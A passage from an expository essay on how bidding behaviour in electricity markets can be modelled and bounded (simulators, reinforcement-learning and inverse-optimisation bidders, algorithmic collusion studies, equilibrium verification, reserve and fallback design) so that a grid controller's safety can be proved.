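People who build these models often reply that they are not trying to forecast. Bower and Bunn recommended modelling a new market in advance to "develop intuition and to challenge untested ideas". Equilibrium models become hard to solve when firms own dozens of different plants, offers come in steps and transmission lines reach capacity, whereas a simulator can run with all of these at once. Its firms respond to the rules the modeller sets, so it can also suggest how behaviour might change. A model fitted to old bids can't do this, a limitation identified in the Lucas critique.

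*Evaluation of Market Rules Using a Multi-Agent System Method* (2010) treats the California crisis as an example of what can happen when a market opens without rigorous testing. It simulates rules that were proposed to limit market power in California and modelled on PJM's. A test like this might reveal a loophole such as megawatt laundering before traders find it, provided the simulated firms can sell across the state border.

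This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't cover every use. A simulator used to choose between two market rules must get at least the direction of the effect right, and different simulators can disagree on that. The 2022 review describes a study by Johannes Viehmann and colleagues in which uniform pricing gave higher prices than the alternative in every setting, the reverse of Bower and Bunn's result. The study simulated balancing auctions with Q-learning firms, so both the market and the learning rule differed from Bower and Bunn's, and it is hard to say which caused the disagreement.

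The defence is strongest when a single bad case is useful. If a simulated market settles into a pattern that leaves 50 MW of spare capacity, the engineers can check whether real firms could do the same and whether the controller would cope. They can do this without knowing how likely the pattern is, even if the learning rule is crude. AMIRIS is fast enough for its developers to aim at a thousand simulated years a day, so a search could test many cases. If it finds nothing, that may only mean that the simulated firms were less inventive than real traders.

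## Bidders trained by machine learning or fitted to past bids

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of scores in simpler learning rules with a neural network, so a simulated firm can bid any price and respond to demand forecasts. Other methods infer firms' costs or bidding habits from past market results. Either approach could give a verifier more realistic bidders than hand-written rules do.

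### How a neural network learns to bid

*ASSUME* (Harder, Miskiw and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulator of the same name from a group of German universities and research institutes. Each simulated power station is an agent, a program that chooses actions and learns from the results. The state of the market includes everything that affects what happens next, but each agent observes only part of it. According to ASSUME's *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, a power station observes its current capacity, its marginal cost, and forecasts of prices and residual load (here, demand minus wind and solar output). It then bids two prices, one for the minimum output at which it can run and one for the rest. The modeller chooses the reward, which is usually profit.

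Suppose a 200 MW unit has a marginal cost of £40 and a minimum output of 80 MW. It offers the first 80 MW at £20, to avoid a shutdown, and the other 120 MW at £60. If the market price is £50, it sells 80 MW and its reward is £800. If the price is £70, it sells everything and its reward is £6,000.

Two neural networks learn from these results. The actor turns observations into prices, and the critic estimates how much profit a given price will bring, now and later. After each round, the program corrects the critic's estimate using the actual reward, then adjusts the actor towards prices with higher estimated profit.

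This works reliably for one learner in a stable market. With several learners, each one's best action depends on what the others have learned. In the two-firm market, A earns £32,000 by running both units if B withholds, but only £4,000 if B doesn't. A critic trained while B was withholding therefore overestimates A's profit from running both units once B stops. The usual guarantees that learning will settle no longer apply.

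ASSUME handles this by giving each critic the whole state of the market and every agent's action during training, so a change in A's profit can be traced to its cause. Once training ends, each actor uses only its own observation. This method is more stable, and Harder and colleagues report simulations with more than 150 learning agents. But no real company sees its rivals' offers while it learns, so the order in which simulated firms discover strategies is a poor guide to what happens in the months after a new controller starts work.

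The ASSUME documentation warns that the results are hard to judge. An agent's reward can rise because it has found a temporary weakness in its rivals, and the version of the agents with the highest average reward may behave very differently from the final version. The program saves both and uses the final one for evaluation, so a proof that used the highest-reward version would cover a different market from the one evaluated.

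### Tests against theory and against prices

ASSUME's *Example Simulations* include full-year runs of the German market for 2019 and 2021 with power stations that learn. *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (2025) describes the framework's prices as resembling real German ones. That is encouraging, but the Austrian simulation showed that prices can look right overall and still be wrong in individual hours. The German runs also merge plants smaller than 300 MW into larger units to speed up learning. This may matter because in Texas it was the small firms that offered only a fraction of their capacity.

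Other studies compare learned offers with theory. *How Satisfactory Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods Simulate Electricity Market Dynamics?* (2024) uses bi-level optimisation as its benchmark, which calculates a firm's most profitable offer while accounting for how the market will clear. It also adds a case with 150 power plants. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zonal Ancillary Markets* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025) compares learning agents with two exact methods of finding an equilibrium in reserve markets. The learning agents produced lower market costs, but the division of profits among participants varied more.

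Xu, Jing and Pan (2026), in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, argue that most studies check only whether the training curves flatten. A curve can also flatten because the network gets no useful signal about which way to move its bids. Suppose the price cap is £100 and the network proposes £120. If the program cuts the offer to £100, proposals of £110 and £130 would have earned the same, so the network can't tell which direction is better. Xu and colleagues list 12 earlier studies. In nine of them the agents' bids met none of the requirements of a real market's bid format, and in only one did they meet all of them.

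To fix this, they use a format that always produces a valid offer, and they measure exploitability. After training, they freeze every firm except one, train that firm again, and measure how much more it can earn. In a simulated network with 39 connection points, exploitability was at most 1.27 per cent and averaged about 0.2 per cent, so the outcome was close to a Nash equilibrium.

This is a much better test than a flat curve, but it has two limitations when used in a proof. The retrained firm may not find its best reply, so the true gain could be larger. Also, in the two-firm market, "A only" and "B only" both have zero exploitability, although one may overload a line that the other does not.

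### Working back from offers to costs

Chen, Paschalidis and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Past Bids to Participate Strategically in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets*, use a method called inverse optimisation. Ordinary optimisation starts with a firm's costs and finds its best offer. The inverse problem starts with the offers, assumes that each was a best reply to the others, and finds the costs that would make this true. In their model a firm's marginal cost is

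k + h × fuel price + m × output

Each firm's offer is a straight line with a publicly known slope m, and the firm chooses only where the line starts. The analyst wants to find k and h.

Suppose there are two equal firms and m is 0.1. For each extra dollar, a firm's rival sells 10 MW more, so a best reply has a markup of one-tenth of the firm's output. The analyst then works through the record:

1. On the first day fuel costs $10, each firm produces 50 MW and the price is $24. The markup must be $5, so marginal cost is $19.
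2. The slope accounts for $5 of that, which leaves k + 10h = 14.
3. On the second day fuel costs $30, output is the same and the price is $40. The same steps give k + 30h = 30.
4. The two equations give h = 0.8 and k = 6.

If fuel costs $20 on a third day and each firm has to produce 60 MW, marginal cost is $28, the markup is $6 and the predicted price is $34.

Real records never fit an equilibrium exactly, so Chen and colleagues choose the costs that minimize the largest departure from equilibrium across all observations. Several sets of costs may do this equally well. Their program splits the record in half at random, estimates costs from one half, and predicts the offers in the other. It repeats this up to 10,000 times to find the costs that predict best.

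They tested the method on simulated data with 2 to 10 suppliers, 200 past observations and errors of up to 1 per cent in the recorded offers. The best estimates of k and h differed from the true values by 0.9 to 3.4 per cent on average. On 100 new cases, the predicted offers were off by 0.05 to 0.10 on average, where a typical offer was about 20. They also tested demand and fuel prices outside the ranges in the past data, which were 50 to 100 for demand and 10 to 30 for fuel prices.

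| Average error in the predicted offers | 2 suppliers | 3 suppliers | 4 suppliers | 5 suppliers | 10 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the range (demand 45, fuel 8) | 0.154 | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| In the middle (demand 75, fuel 20) | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.100 |
| Above the range (demand 110, fuel 35) | 0.278 | 0.114 | 0.111 | 0.140 | 0.162 |

The errors above the range are larger but still small, as expected when the same equilibrium model generated both the past and new offers. The test shows that the method can recover costs from firms that behave as it assumes, but not whether real firms behave that way.

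Contracts the analyst doesn't know about can make the estimate of k wrong. Suppose each firm in the example had already sold 40 MW at a fixed price. Its net position is then 10 MW, so its markup is $1 and its true marginal cost on the first day is $23. An analyst unaware of the contracts still estimates k = 6, but the correct value is 10. The predictions stay accurate until the contracts expire, after which every predicted price is $4 too low.

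Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that seems useful to a verifier. If the observations are independent, then with a stated confidence, a new set of offers will fit the estimated costs about as well as the worst past set did, except with probability δ. For five suppliers and 95 per cent confidence, 100 observations give a δ of about 16 per cent, and a year of hourly observations gives about 0.2 per cent. Reducing δ to one in a million would take about 17 million hourly observations, or more than 1,900 years of data.

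Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to decisions that are linked over time, which makes it suitable for batteries. It infers rewards that would explain a battery's record of charging and discharging, but many rewards can explain the same record. Another approach ignores motives and trains a network to predict each firm's offer curve directly from demand, fuel prices and past offers. In 2024, Tang, Guo, Zheng and Chen published a machine-learning framework for forecasting individual bids in real markets. Direct prediction avoids the false assumption that firms are in equilibrium, but it is the approach most exposed to the Lucas critique.

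### Whether AI participants have an equilibrium

If companies let machine-learning models make their decisions, there may not be a stable outcome for a proof to assume. *On the Existence of AI Equilibrium in Electricity Markets* (Dvorkin, 2026) proves a result for wind producers that each train a model to forecast their output. The day-ahead market pays for the forecast, and the real-time market prices any deviation from it, so the most accurate forecast isn't always the most profitable.

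An equilibrium is a set of trained models that no producer would want to change. Dvorkin shows that exactly one exists if the models are convex in their parameters (roughly, training can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best), there are at least as many training examples as input features, and the grid can meet demand in every example. Kernel regression, a standard statistical method, satisfies the convexity condition, but deep neural networks generally do not.

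He simulated six wind farms that could cover 38 per cent of peak load on a 24-point test network.

| Forecasts | Typical forecast error | Day-ahead cost | Real-time cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 88 MWh | $37,459 | $1,764 | $39,223 |
| At equilibrium | 395 MWh | $38,154 | $172 | $38,326 |

The equilibrium is cheaper for the whole system, although its forecast errors are more than four times as large. Some farms consistently forecast too much and others too little, depending on where they are in the network. A grid controller that took these forecasts at face value when setting reserves would be relying on numbers that the farms' owners never meant to be accurate.

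The uniqueness result is valuable because it removes the need to choose among equilibria. But the producers in this model take prices as given, and the equilibrium matches the plan a single cost-minimising operator would choose. The model therefore has no producer like Firm A, which gains by leaving a unit out. Dvorkin lists as open questions whether the use of AI in real markets is converging to an equilibrium and which market rules might prevent it.

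### Language models as simulated bidders

A language model can bid without any training in the market if the modeller describes the rules and the firm's position in words and asks for an offer. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) cites several recent papers on this, including one that uses simulated bidders to help predict prices and another that generates bidding strategies automatically.

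*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) compares a language model with random bidding and with a simple learning rule in simulated repeated auctions where neighbours trade power. The rule mostly repeats its best offer so far and sometimes tries another. The language model traded more in the early rounds because it didn't need to experiment first. In a market unlike the one used for learning, the simple rule did much worse and the language model still did well. This is promising, because models fitted to past bids are worst at reacting sensibly to new conditions. But the study measured how profitably the language model bids, and the small Texas firms show that profitable bidding can be a bad prediction of what companies do.

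*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) compares language models with people, though outside electricity. According to its title, auction designs rank in the same order with either kind of bidder. That would help in choosing between market rules, but a proof about reserves needs the amounts as well as the order.

Tests on past markets are also harder to trust with language models. Their training text may include accounts of the California crisis or of European prices in 2021, so a good match with those events could come from memorized text. Only market data from after a model's training cutoff would provide an out-of-sample test, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time enough data exists.

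### High prices without an agreement

Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed in 2020 that simple learning algorithms can settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to collude. Abada and Lambin studied the same question for electricity storage, with Tesla's battery-bidding software as their motivating example. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, reports that Abada and Lambin found "seemingly collusive" outcomes with high prices, and that this effect weakened as more participants joined.

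The dispute is mainly about whether the learners are really colluding. Firms that collude pass up an immediate gain because rivals would punish them for taking it. Two learners can also charge high prices because neither has discovered that another strategy would earn it more, as with the Q-learning versions of A and B. The review argues that some earlier findings of collusion do not hold up under random noise, and that more thorough exploration would plausibly break up such high-price outcomes, so better algorithms may collude less.

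Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to tell the two apart. They trained four generators with deep reinforcement learning in 18 versions of a small market, with and without limits on the transmission lines. Prices rose well above cost mainly when the line limits applied. They then chose three suspicious cases and ran three tests on each:

- They forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit and watched whether the others cut their offers to punish it, then relented.
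- They retrained the generators with almost no memory or concern for future profit.
- They let each generator in turn make its best reply, to see whether deviating paid at first and cost more later.

In both low-demand cases, the rivals punished the deviation and later returned to their old offers, and deviating was profitable only in the short run. In the third case, at medium demand, the rivals did not punish the deviation, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high prices to ordinary market power behind full transmission lines.

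The second test gave a less clear result than Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's summary suggests. They had expected short-sighted generators to offer lower prices, but the generators generally didn't. Most of the high price in these markets may therefore come from the network. The punishment did disappear, and on that basis they counted the test as support for collusion. The original test market was also designed so that strong collusion could arise, and demand never changed during a run. Even in the high-demand versions, demand was only about 61 per cent of capacity, so the experiment provides little evidence about hours when reserves are short. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call the results an alarm bell and not a conclusion.

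Simulated agents can also learn to hold back capacity, as Eschenbaum, Greber and Szehr (2025) found in *Multi-Agent Deep Hedging* with agents that traded power with each other on synthetic data.

### Shared software in Australia

Evidence from real bids is much rarer. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market, where the operator publishes the bids for every five-minute interval. Most owners set goals and limits, and software called an "autobidder" calculates and submits the bids. Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known.

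Eschenbaum's test is a version of the best-response test. For evening peaks, he took capacity that a battery had priced out of the market, lowered its bid to the market price, and recalculated the whole auction. He also estimated what the stored energy would have been worth later. If the battery had given up profit, he checked whether the change would have reduced the profits of other companies' batteries that used the same software. His conduct parameter is 0 if a battery's bids serve only its owner and 1 if they give those other batteries' profits equal weight.

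The estimate was close to 1, but only when one provider ran between about 30 and 70 per cent of the battery capacity priced near the market price. Below 30 per cent there was no effect, and above 70 per cent there were too few separate owners to test. He estimated the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year. As a check, he drew 500 random groups of similar batteries with different software, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did.

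This is strong evidence for a single study, although it depends on the estimated value of stored energy and holds every other firm's bids fixed. It doesn't show that the software learned to collude, because a program that used one forecast and one method for all its customers might produce the same pattern. Eschenbaum found that bids from the same provider moved together. The capacity was still offered at higher prices, so a controller could have called on it.

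The finding matters more for how a proof treats probabilities. Suppose five separately owned batteries each hold back on one evening in ten. If they decide independently, all five hold back together on one evening in 100,000. If one program decides for all of them, all five could hold back together on one evening in ten. A model that assumed separately owned firms act independently would not account for this.

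Regulators have so far mostly issued warnings. According to Eschenbaum, the Australian Energy Market Commission argued in 2024 that algorithmic bidding was already pervasive in its market and that the market was increasingly vulnerable to algorithmic collusion. The Dutch financial markets authority raised similar concerns that year.

### Faster change than validation

Simulations of an electricity market may become more faithful when companies bid through software. Two bidding programs are easier to study than dozens of traders, and a regulator with access to the programs themselves could run them through a simulated shortage. That would show how they respond far better than any inference from past prices.

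An agent trained in ASSUME is a different program from a commercial autobidder, which works from its owner's risk limits and its provider's forecasts. The agent isn't a model of the autobidder just because both are called AI. Providers also have commercial reasons to keep their code secret.

Software can also change its behaviour across many plants at once. In July 2025 Australia began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held. Eschenbaum found that batteries with the same software provider then bid even more alike, so a simulator fitted to the first half of that year would have underestimated how closely they moved together. A software update could also change how they bid overnight. If a provider issued an update every month, each version would leave a record of about 720 hours. Even if no hour were bad and the hours were independent, that record could only show that the chance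 of a bad hour was below about 0.4 per cent. Running the program in simulation would supply as many hours as anyone wanted, but the other companies in that simulated market would again be models.

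## Proving safety for a range of bidding behaviour

If a proof relies on one predicted set of offers, its guarantee may not hold when the prediction is wrong. A set-valued model instead describes a range of possible behaviours without predicting which will occur, and the proof must show that the controller is safe for all of them. Narrow sets require strong assumptions about how companies decide, and checking safety over them can take a computer a very long time. Widening the set reduces both problems, but the controller then has to hold more backup.

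### Every equilibrium

The narrowest set of bidding behaviours worth considering contains every Nash equilibrium of the market. Computer scientists use the term rational verification for checking a system against such a set. According to *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023), the system has to satisfy a property only when the other participants behave rationally, given their own objectives. In the two-firm market, the verifier would examine all three equilibria and reject a controller that needs 200 MW of spare capacity, because the equilibrium in which firms choose at random leaves only 50 MW in three hours out of 14.

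*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes a tool for this, the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE). The user writes each participant's goal, and the claim to check, in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "every request for reserve eventually gets an answer". EVE can check whether the claim holds in some equilibrium or in every one, and whether the system has an equilibrium at all. Without this last check, a verifier could certify any controller in a market that has no equilibrium, such as the two towns joined by a 50 MW line, because a claim about every equilibrium is automatically true when there are none.

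A goal in this notation is either met or missed, so it doesn't easily express that Firm A prefers £32,000 to £16,000. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) also covers participants who care about their average payoff, which is closer to how a power company behaves. It shows that with goals in linear temporal logic, the main problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ with problem size n. That is about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6. Restricting the goals to a simpler class of response properties makes the problems far easier, and in some settings the running time grows only polynomially.

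PRISM-games, a tool that handles chance as well as strategy, gives a better idea of practical limits. It builds the whole game before checking anything, and each variable can take only finitely many values, as *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) explains, so prices have to come in steps. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) reports how long it takes to solve a single game in which two players each choose once. These are the results for randomly generated games, using the faster of two solvers:

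| Choices per player | Equilibria | Solution time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.04 seconds |
| 8 | 13 | 0.4 seconds |
| 12 | 27 | 46 seconds |
| 16 | 81 | 40 minutes |

A firm with two units and four possible prices for each has 16 possible offers. A market model may need to solve a game with this many choices per firm for every combination of demand and plant status. Another type of game, with 12 choices per player, had 523,251 equilibria and took an hour and three-quarters to solve. The 2020 version of the method also divides the participants into only two groups, although *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extends it to more groups for a restricted class of games.

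PRISM-games also looks only for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff or the lowest total cost, whereas a safety proof must cover the others too. In the two-firm market, it would select the equilibrium in which B withholds, where the firms earn £46,000 between them and spare capacity is 250 MW. The random equilibrium earns them only £30,000 on average, so the tool would never select it, even though it is the only case that breaks the requirement. For properties with no time limit, PRISM-games also can't guarantee how close its computed values are to the exact ones.

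Better software could remove some of these limits, but it wouldn't help with firms that aren't in equilibrium, such as the small Texas generators that offered a fraction of their capacity, or with the years a new market may take to settle.

### Bidders who learn without regret

A weaker assumption is that firms learn from experience. A firm's regret is the average profit it would have earned by repeating the best single offer every hour, minus the average profit it earned. A firm is a no-regret learner if its regret falls to zero or below over time. Several simple algorithms achieve this whatever the rivals do. Firms that play a Nash equilibrium every hour also meet the condition, and so can firms whose offers never converge.

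Suppose the two firms repeat this pattern every ten hours:

| Hours | Who leaves out a unit | A's hourly profit | B's hourly profit | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A only | £16,000 | £28,000 | 250 MW |
| 3 | B only | £32,000 | £14,000 | 250 MW |
| 3 | Both | £16,000 | £14,000 | 50 MW |

A earns £208,000 in ten hours. It would have earned the same by always running both units, and £160,000 by always leaving one out. B earns £196,000, and would also have earned the same by always running both. Neither firm has any regret, but spare capacity is below 200 MW in 30 per cent of hours, compared with 21 per cent in the random equilibrium.

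A verifier can find the worst such pattern by linear programming, because the no-regret conditions are linear inequalities in the share of hours spent in each row. If each firm either offers a unit at cost or leaves it out, the worst case is 30 per cent. This bound on shortages doesn't depend on choosing an equilibrium, but it is far too loose to be useful here. The programme also grows quickly with the number of firms, since it has a variable for every combination of offers.

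Most published results on no-regret learners bound costs instead. The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, identified a type of proof whose bounds extend from Nash equilibria to no-regret learners. Write C(s) for the total cost when the participants choose s, and s* for the cheapest outcome. A game is smooth if, for some numbers λ and μ, with μ less than 1, every s satisfies

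sum of each participant's cost if it alone switched to its part in s* ≤ λ × C(s*) + μ × C(s)

In a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so C(s) is no larger than the left-hand side. Therefore

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*)

The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to show that no participant would lower its cost by making one particular change of strategy. No-regret learners also do at least as well on average as they would with that change, so the same bound applies to their average cost. In a road network where the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3, so selfish drivers cause at most 2.5 times the minimum total delay. If each driver's route can be up to 10 per cent slower than its best one, the bound rises to about 2.9.

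In *Parameterized Supply Function Bidding*, Johari and Tsitsiklis prove a bound on production cost and price in an electricity-like market. Each of N firms chooses a single number w and offers to supply D − w/p, where D is demand and p is the price. With more than two firms, neither production cost nor price at equilibrium exceeds 1 + 1/(N − 2) times its competitive level. Each is therefore at most a third higher with five firms and at most doubled with three.

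This proof covers only Nash equilibria, so Roughgarden's extension to learners doesn't automatically apply. It also assumes that firms have no capacity limits. Johari and Tsitsiklis left these limits out because letting firms declare their capacity would create equilibria in which the declared amounts add up exactly to demand, with "astronomical prices". They say this behaviour appeared in California in 2000. A proof about reserves has to cover these equilibria, because they leave no spare capacity.

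Lin and Bitar (2017), in *A Structural Characterization of Market Power in Electric Power Networks*, add capacity limits and transmission lines, but require each firm to offer its full capacity. For a market without line limits, their bound on the ratio of equilibrium cost to minimum cost is

1 + (market share) / (residual supply index − 1)

for the firm with the largest value. The market share is the firm's capacity divided by demand, up to a maximum of 1, and the residual supply index is the capacity of all other firms divided by demand. Suppose demand is 38 GW and five owners have 10 GW each. The market share is 10/38 and the index is 40/38, so equilibrium costs could be up to six times the minimum. If demand reaches 40 GW, the bound no longer applies, and Lin and Bitar give an example in which the loss is then unlimited.

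They compared the matching price bound with prices in the British Pool in the winter of 1999–2000. The bound closely followed the upper edge of the prices, apart from a few outliers. However, they estimated the marginal cost from the same prices, and if a proof relied on the bound, each outlier would violate it. They also showed that strengthening a transmission line can raise total generation costs when firms are strategic. An AI controller that safely ran lines closer to their limits could have the same effect.

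A bound on production costs gives little assurance against shortages. In the ten-hour pattern above, production costs are only 28 per cent above the minimum, within the one-third limit for five firms, yet the reserve requirement fails in three hours out of ten. Including a price for blackouts in the total cost doesn't solve this. Roughgarden gives the example of games where participants build a network and pay an infinite cost if it is disconnected. These games aren't smooth, because one participant's change of strategy can disconnect the network. A grid with a very high price on blackouts has a similar problem.

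### Any offer the rules allow

The verifier can also drop assumptions about motives, let the bidders do anything the market rules allow, and treat them as a single opponent trying to break the specification. PRISM-games solves such contests by linear programming, which is often much faster than searching for equilibria, and the modeller doesn't need to know anyone's costs or contracts. Chen, Forejt and colleagues used an earlier version of the tool to check what groups of participants could achieve against the others, and reported potential weaknesses in algorithms that manage energy on small local grids. PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management* describes the example, a neighbourhood that has to shift its demand to avoid peaks.

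The result depends heavily on how much the set allows. In the market with five owners and a demand of 38 GW:

| Owners that withdraw all their plants | Capacity left | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 GW | 12 GW |
| One | 40 GW | 2 GW |
| Two | 30 GW | −8 GW |

If the verifier assumes that at most one owner withdraws, it can prove that supply covers demand with 2 GW to spare. Without this assumption, no controller can pass verification unless it has other sources of power. The technical part of the proof is trivial, so the safety guarantee depends on whether the assumption is true.

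Economics gives some reason to expect that a second owner won't withdraw after the first. *Supply Function Equilibria with Capacity Constraints and Pivotal Suppliers* (Genc and Reynolds, 2010) calls a firm pivotal if its rivals' capacity is so limited that it could raise the price substantially by withholding output. When all five owners are present, none is needed to meet demand. Once one has withdrawn, each of the other four is needed, because the remaining three have only 30 GW. A profit-seeking owner would then earn more by selling 8 GW at the price cap than by withdrawing. But this argument fails if the owner's plants break down, if it doubts that buyers will pay, or if the same bidding software controls its plants and the first owner's and withholds them together.

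A probability estimate doesn't justify the assumption. If each owner independently withdrew in one hour out of 100, two or more would be out at once in about one hour in 1,000, or nearly nine hours a year. If owners withdrew just as often but always in pairs, this would happen in one hour in 40.

Counting owners is also a poor way to state the limit, because five owners who each hold back 3 GW cause a shortage without any of them withdrawing completely. A better assumption is that no more than 10 GW of capacity is ever missing from the auction. This covers one full withdrawal and every combination of partial ones within that limit, and an operator can check it by adding up the offers.

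Market rules can make such a limit more credible. A must-offer duty requires owners to offer whatever their plants can produce. If each owner in the example had to offer at least 8 GW, there would always be 40 GW on offer, even if every owner wanted to withhold. Plants will still break down, so the proof needs an allowance for real faults, and the regulator needs inspectors who can identify false ones. Suppose an owner falsely reports a 2 GW fault and the price rises by £50/MWh. It earns an extra £400,000 an hour on its other 8 GW. If inspectors catch one false report in ten, the penalty must exceed about £4 million an hour to remove the incentive.

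Lin and Bitar leave physical withholding out of their model because most system operators monitor and prohibit it. That omission is reasonable for studying prices under normal enforcement, but a safety proof would need evidence that the enforcement works.

Price caps and financially settled fixed-price contracts make withholding less profitable, which helps if the proof assumes that firms seek profit, but an owner can still offer no capacity. A contract for physical reserve does more because it requires the owner to keep a specific plant ready, provided that the operator tests the plant and the penalty for failure is large.

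Too much power is usually easier to handle than too little, because a controller can decline offers but can't create them. The controller still needs the authority to reduce output and some money to pay for the reduction.

### Stated assumptions, monitoring and fallback

Since no assumption about bidders is certain, the operator can write it down formally and check it while the grid is running. The main controller then has a conditional proof, for example that supply covers demand with 2 GW to spare whenever no more than 10 GW is missing. As in the arrangement that Skalse and colleagues suggest, a monitor watches the condition and hands control to a simpler fallback when it is about to fail. The probability of an unsafe outcome is at most the sum of three terms:

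- the probability of an unsafe outcome while the condition holds
- the probability that the condition fails and the switch comes too late
- the probability that the switch comes in time but the fallback fails

The proof bounds the first term. It can also bound the third term if the fallback doesn't depend on the offers that have just disappeared. The second term depends on how much warning the operator gets.

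A fallback for the 8 GW gap could combine 5 GW of batteries, hydro plants and fast gas turbines under contract with 3 GW of demand from customers who have agreed to be cut off. It could guarantee only that there will be no uncontrolled blackout and that nobody outside the agreement loses power, which is weaker than the main controller's guarantee but still useful.

The fallback also has to work from whatever state the main controller leaves the grid in. If the main controller has emptied the batteries to save money, the fallback can't draw on them. The main controller must therefore keep the grid in states from which the fallback can recover, and the safety proof must show that it does. This requirement removes some of the savings from a clever controller, because it can't use the emergency reserves even on quiet days.

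Detecting the problem, making the switch and starting the backup must together take less time than remains before the shortage. Suppose the spinning machines on the five-owner system store 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. If 8 GW suddenly disappeared, the frequency would fall by one hertz per second and reach the level at which British relays cut off customers in 1.2 seconds, so only equipment that responds automatically could help. If the 8 GW were instead missing from offers an hour before delivery, the operator could call on running plants, batteries and fast turbines. It would be too late to start plants that need several hours to warm up, so to use those the monitor would need a signal earlier than final offers.

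The residual supply index is one candidate, because the operator can calculate it a day ahead from capacity and a demand forecast. Lin and Bitar cite an analysis by Sheffrin that found prices close to competitive on average when the largest producer's index was at least 120 per cent. In the five-owner market the index is 105 per cent, and it would reach 120 per cent only if demand fell to about 33 GW. A low index would be a reason to start slow plants early, since a false alarm only wastes some fuel. But the index is a weak basis for a guarantee, because Sheffrin's finding concerns average prices, not quantities.

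Companies can also exploit a monitor. If the operator pays high prices for emergency power during the fallback, an owner can profit by withdrawing one plant to trigger the fallback and selling the output of another, much as generators in England and Wales did with the capacity payment. The operator can reduce this risk by fixing the price of emergency power in advance and refusing to buy it from owners whose missing plants caused the alarm.

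### Whether wide sets cost too much

One objection is that a set of bidding behaviours wide enough to be believable makes every controller either unsafe or very expensive. To cover withdrawal by all five owners, the operator needs 38 GW of its own backup, in effect a second power system. To cover withdrawal by two, it needs 8 GW, plus any reserve the specification requires. If backup costs £50,000 per megawatt a year, 8 GW costs £400 million a year and 38 GW costs £1.9 billion. The saving Dalrymple hoped for would have to come from Britain's balancing bill, which is just over £3 billion a year, so covering two withdrawals might be worth the money but covering all five would not.

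Grid operators already plan for small sets of events. They commonly hold enough fast backup to survive the sudden loss of the largest single power source, whatever the cause, so they do not have to predict which source will fail. The cost is acceptable because the set is small. Britain's power cut on 9 August 2019 shows the weakness of a small set and the value of a simple fallback. After a lightning strike, a large wind farm and a gas-fired power station lost output almost together, along with many small generators, and the total loss exceeded the backup. Relays cut off about a million customers, the frequency recovered, and the network companies restored supplies within an hour.

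This is a good reply to the claim that planning for a set of events is impractical. It doesn't settle how large the set should be for companies, because companies, unlike failing turbines, can choose to withhold capacity when that is most profitable. An operator could start with the largest owner's full capacity and add a margin for the others, but the size of that margin depends on a judgement about how they will behave.

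Behavioural models can help the operator judge how much reserve to buy. Suppose a model estimates that more than 10 GW will be missing for ten hours a year, but the true figure is 50 hours. The operator then buys too little reserve and uses the fallback for 40 extra hours. This is expensive and increases the risk of a late switch, but the conditional proof remains valid. The models can also estimate how much an owner would gain by falsely reporting a fault, and so how large the penalty must be.

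Engineers can also search for bad cases by training simulated bidders to cause the largest possible shortage within the rules, instead of the largest profit. They could then calculate what each bidding pattern would earn the firms. A pattern that breaks the controller and also makes money needs a new rule or contract before the controller goes live. A pattern that would cost the firms money is less urgent, though the small Texas firms show that it can still happen.
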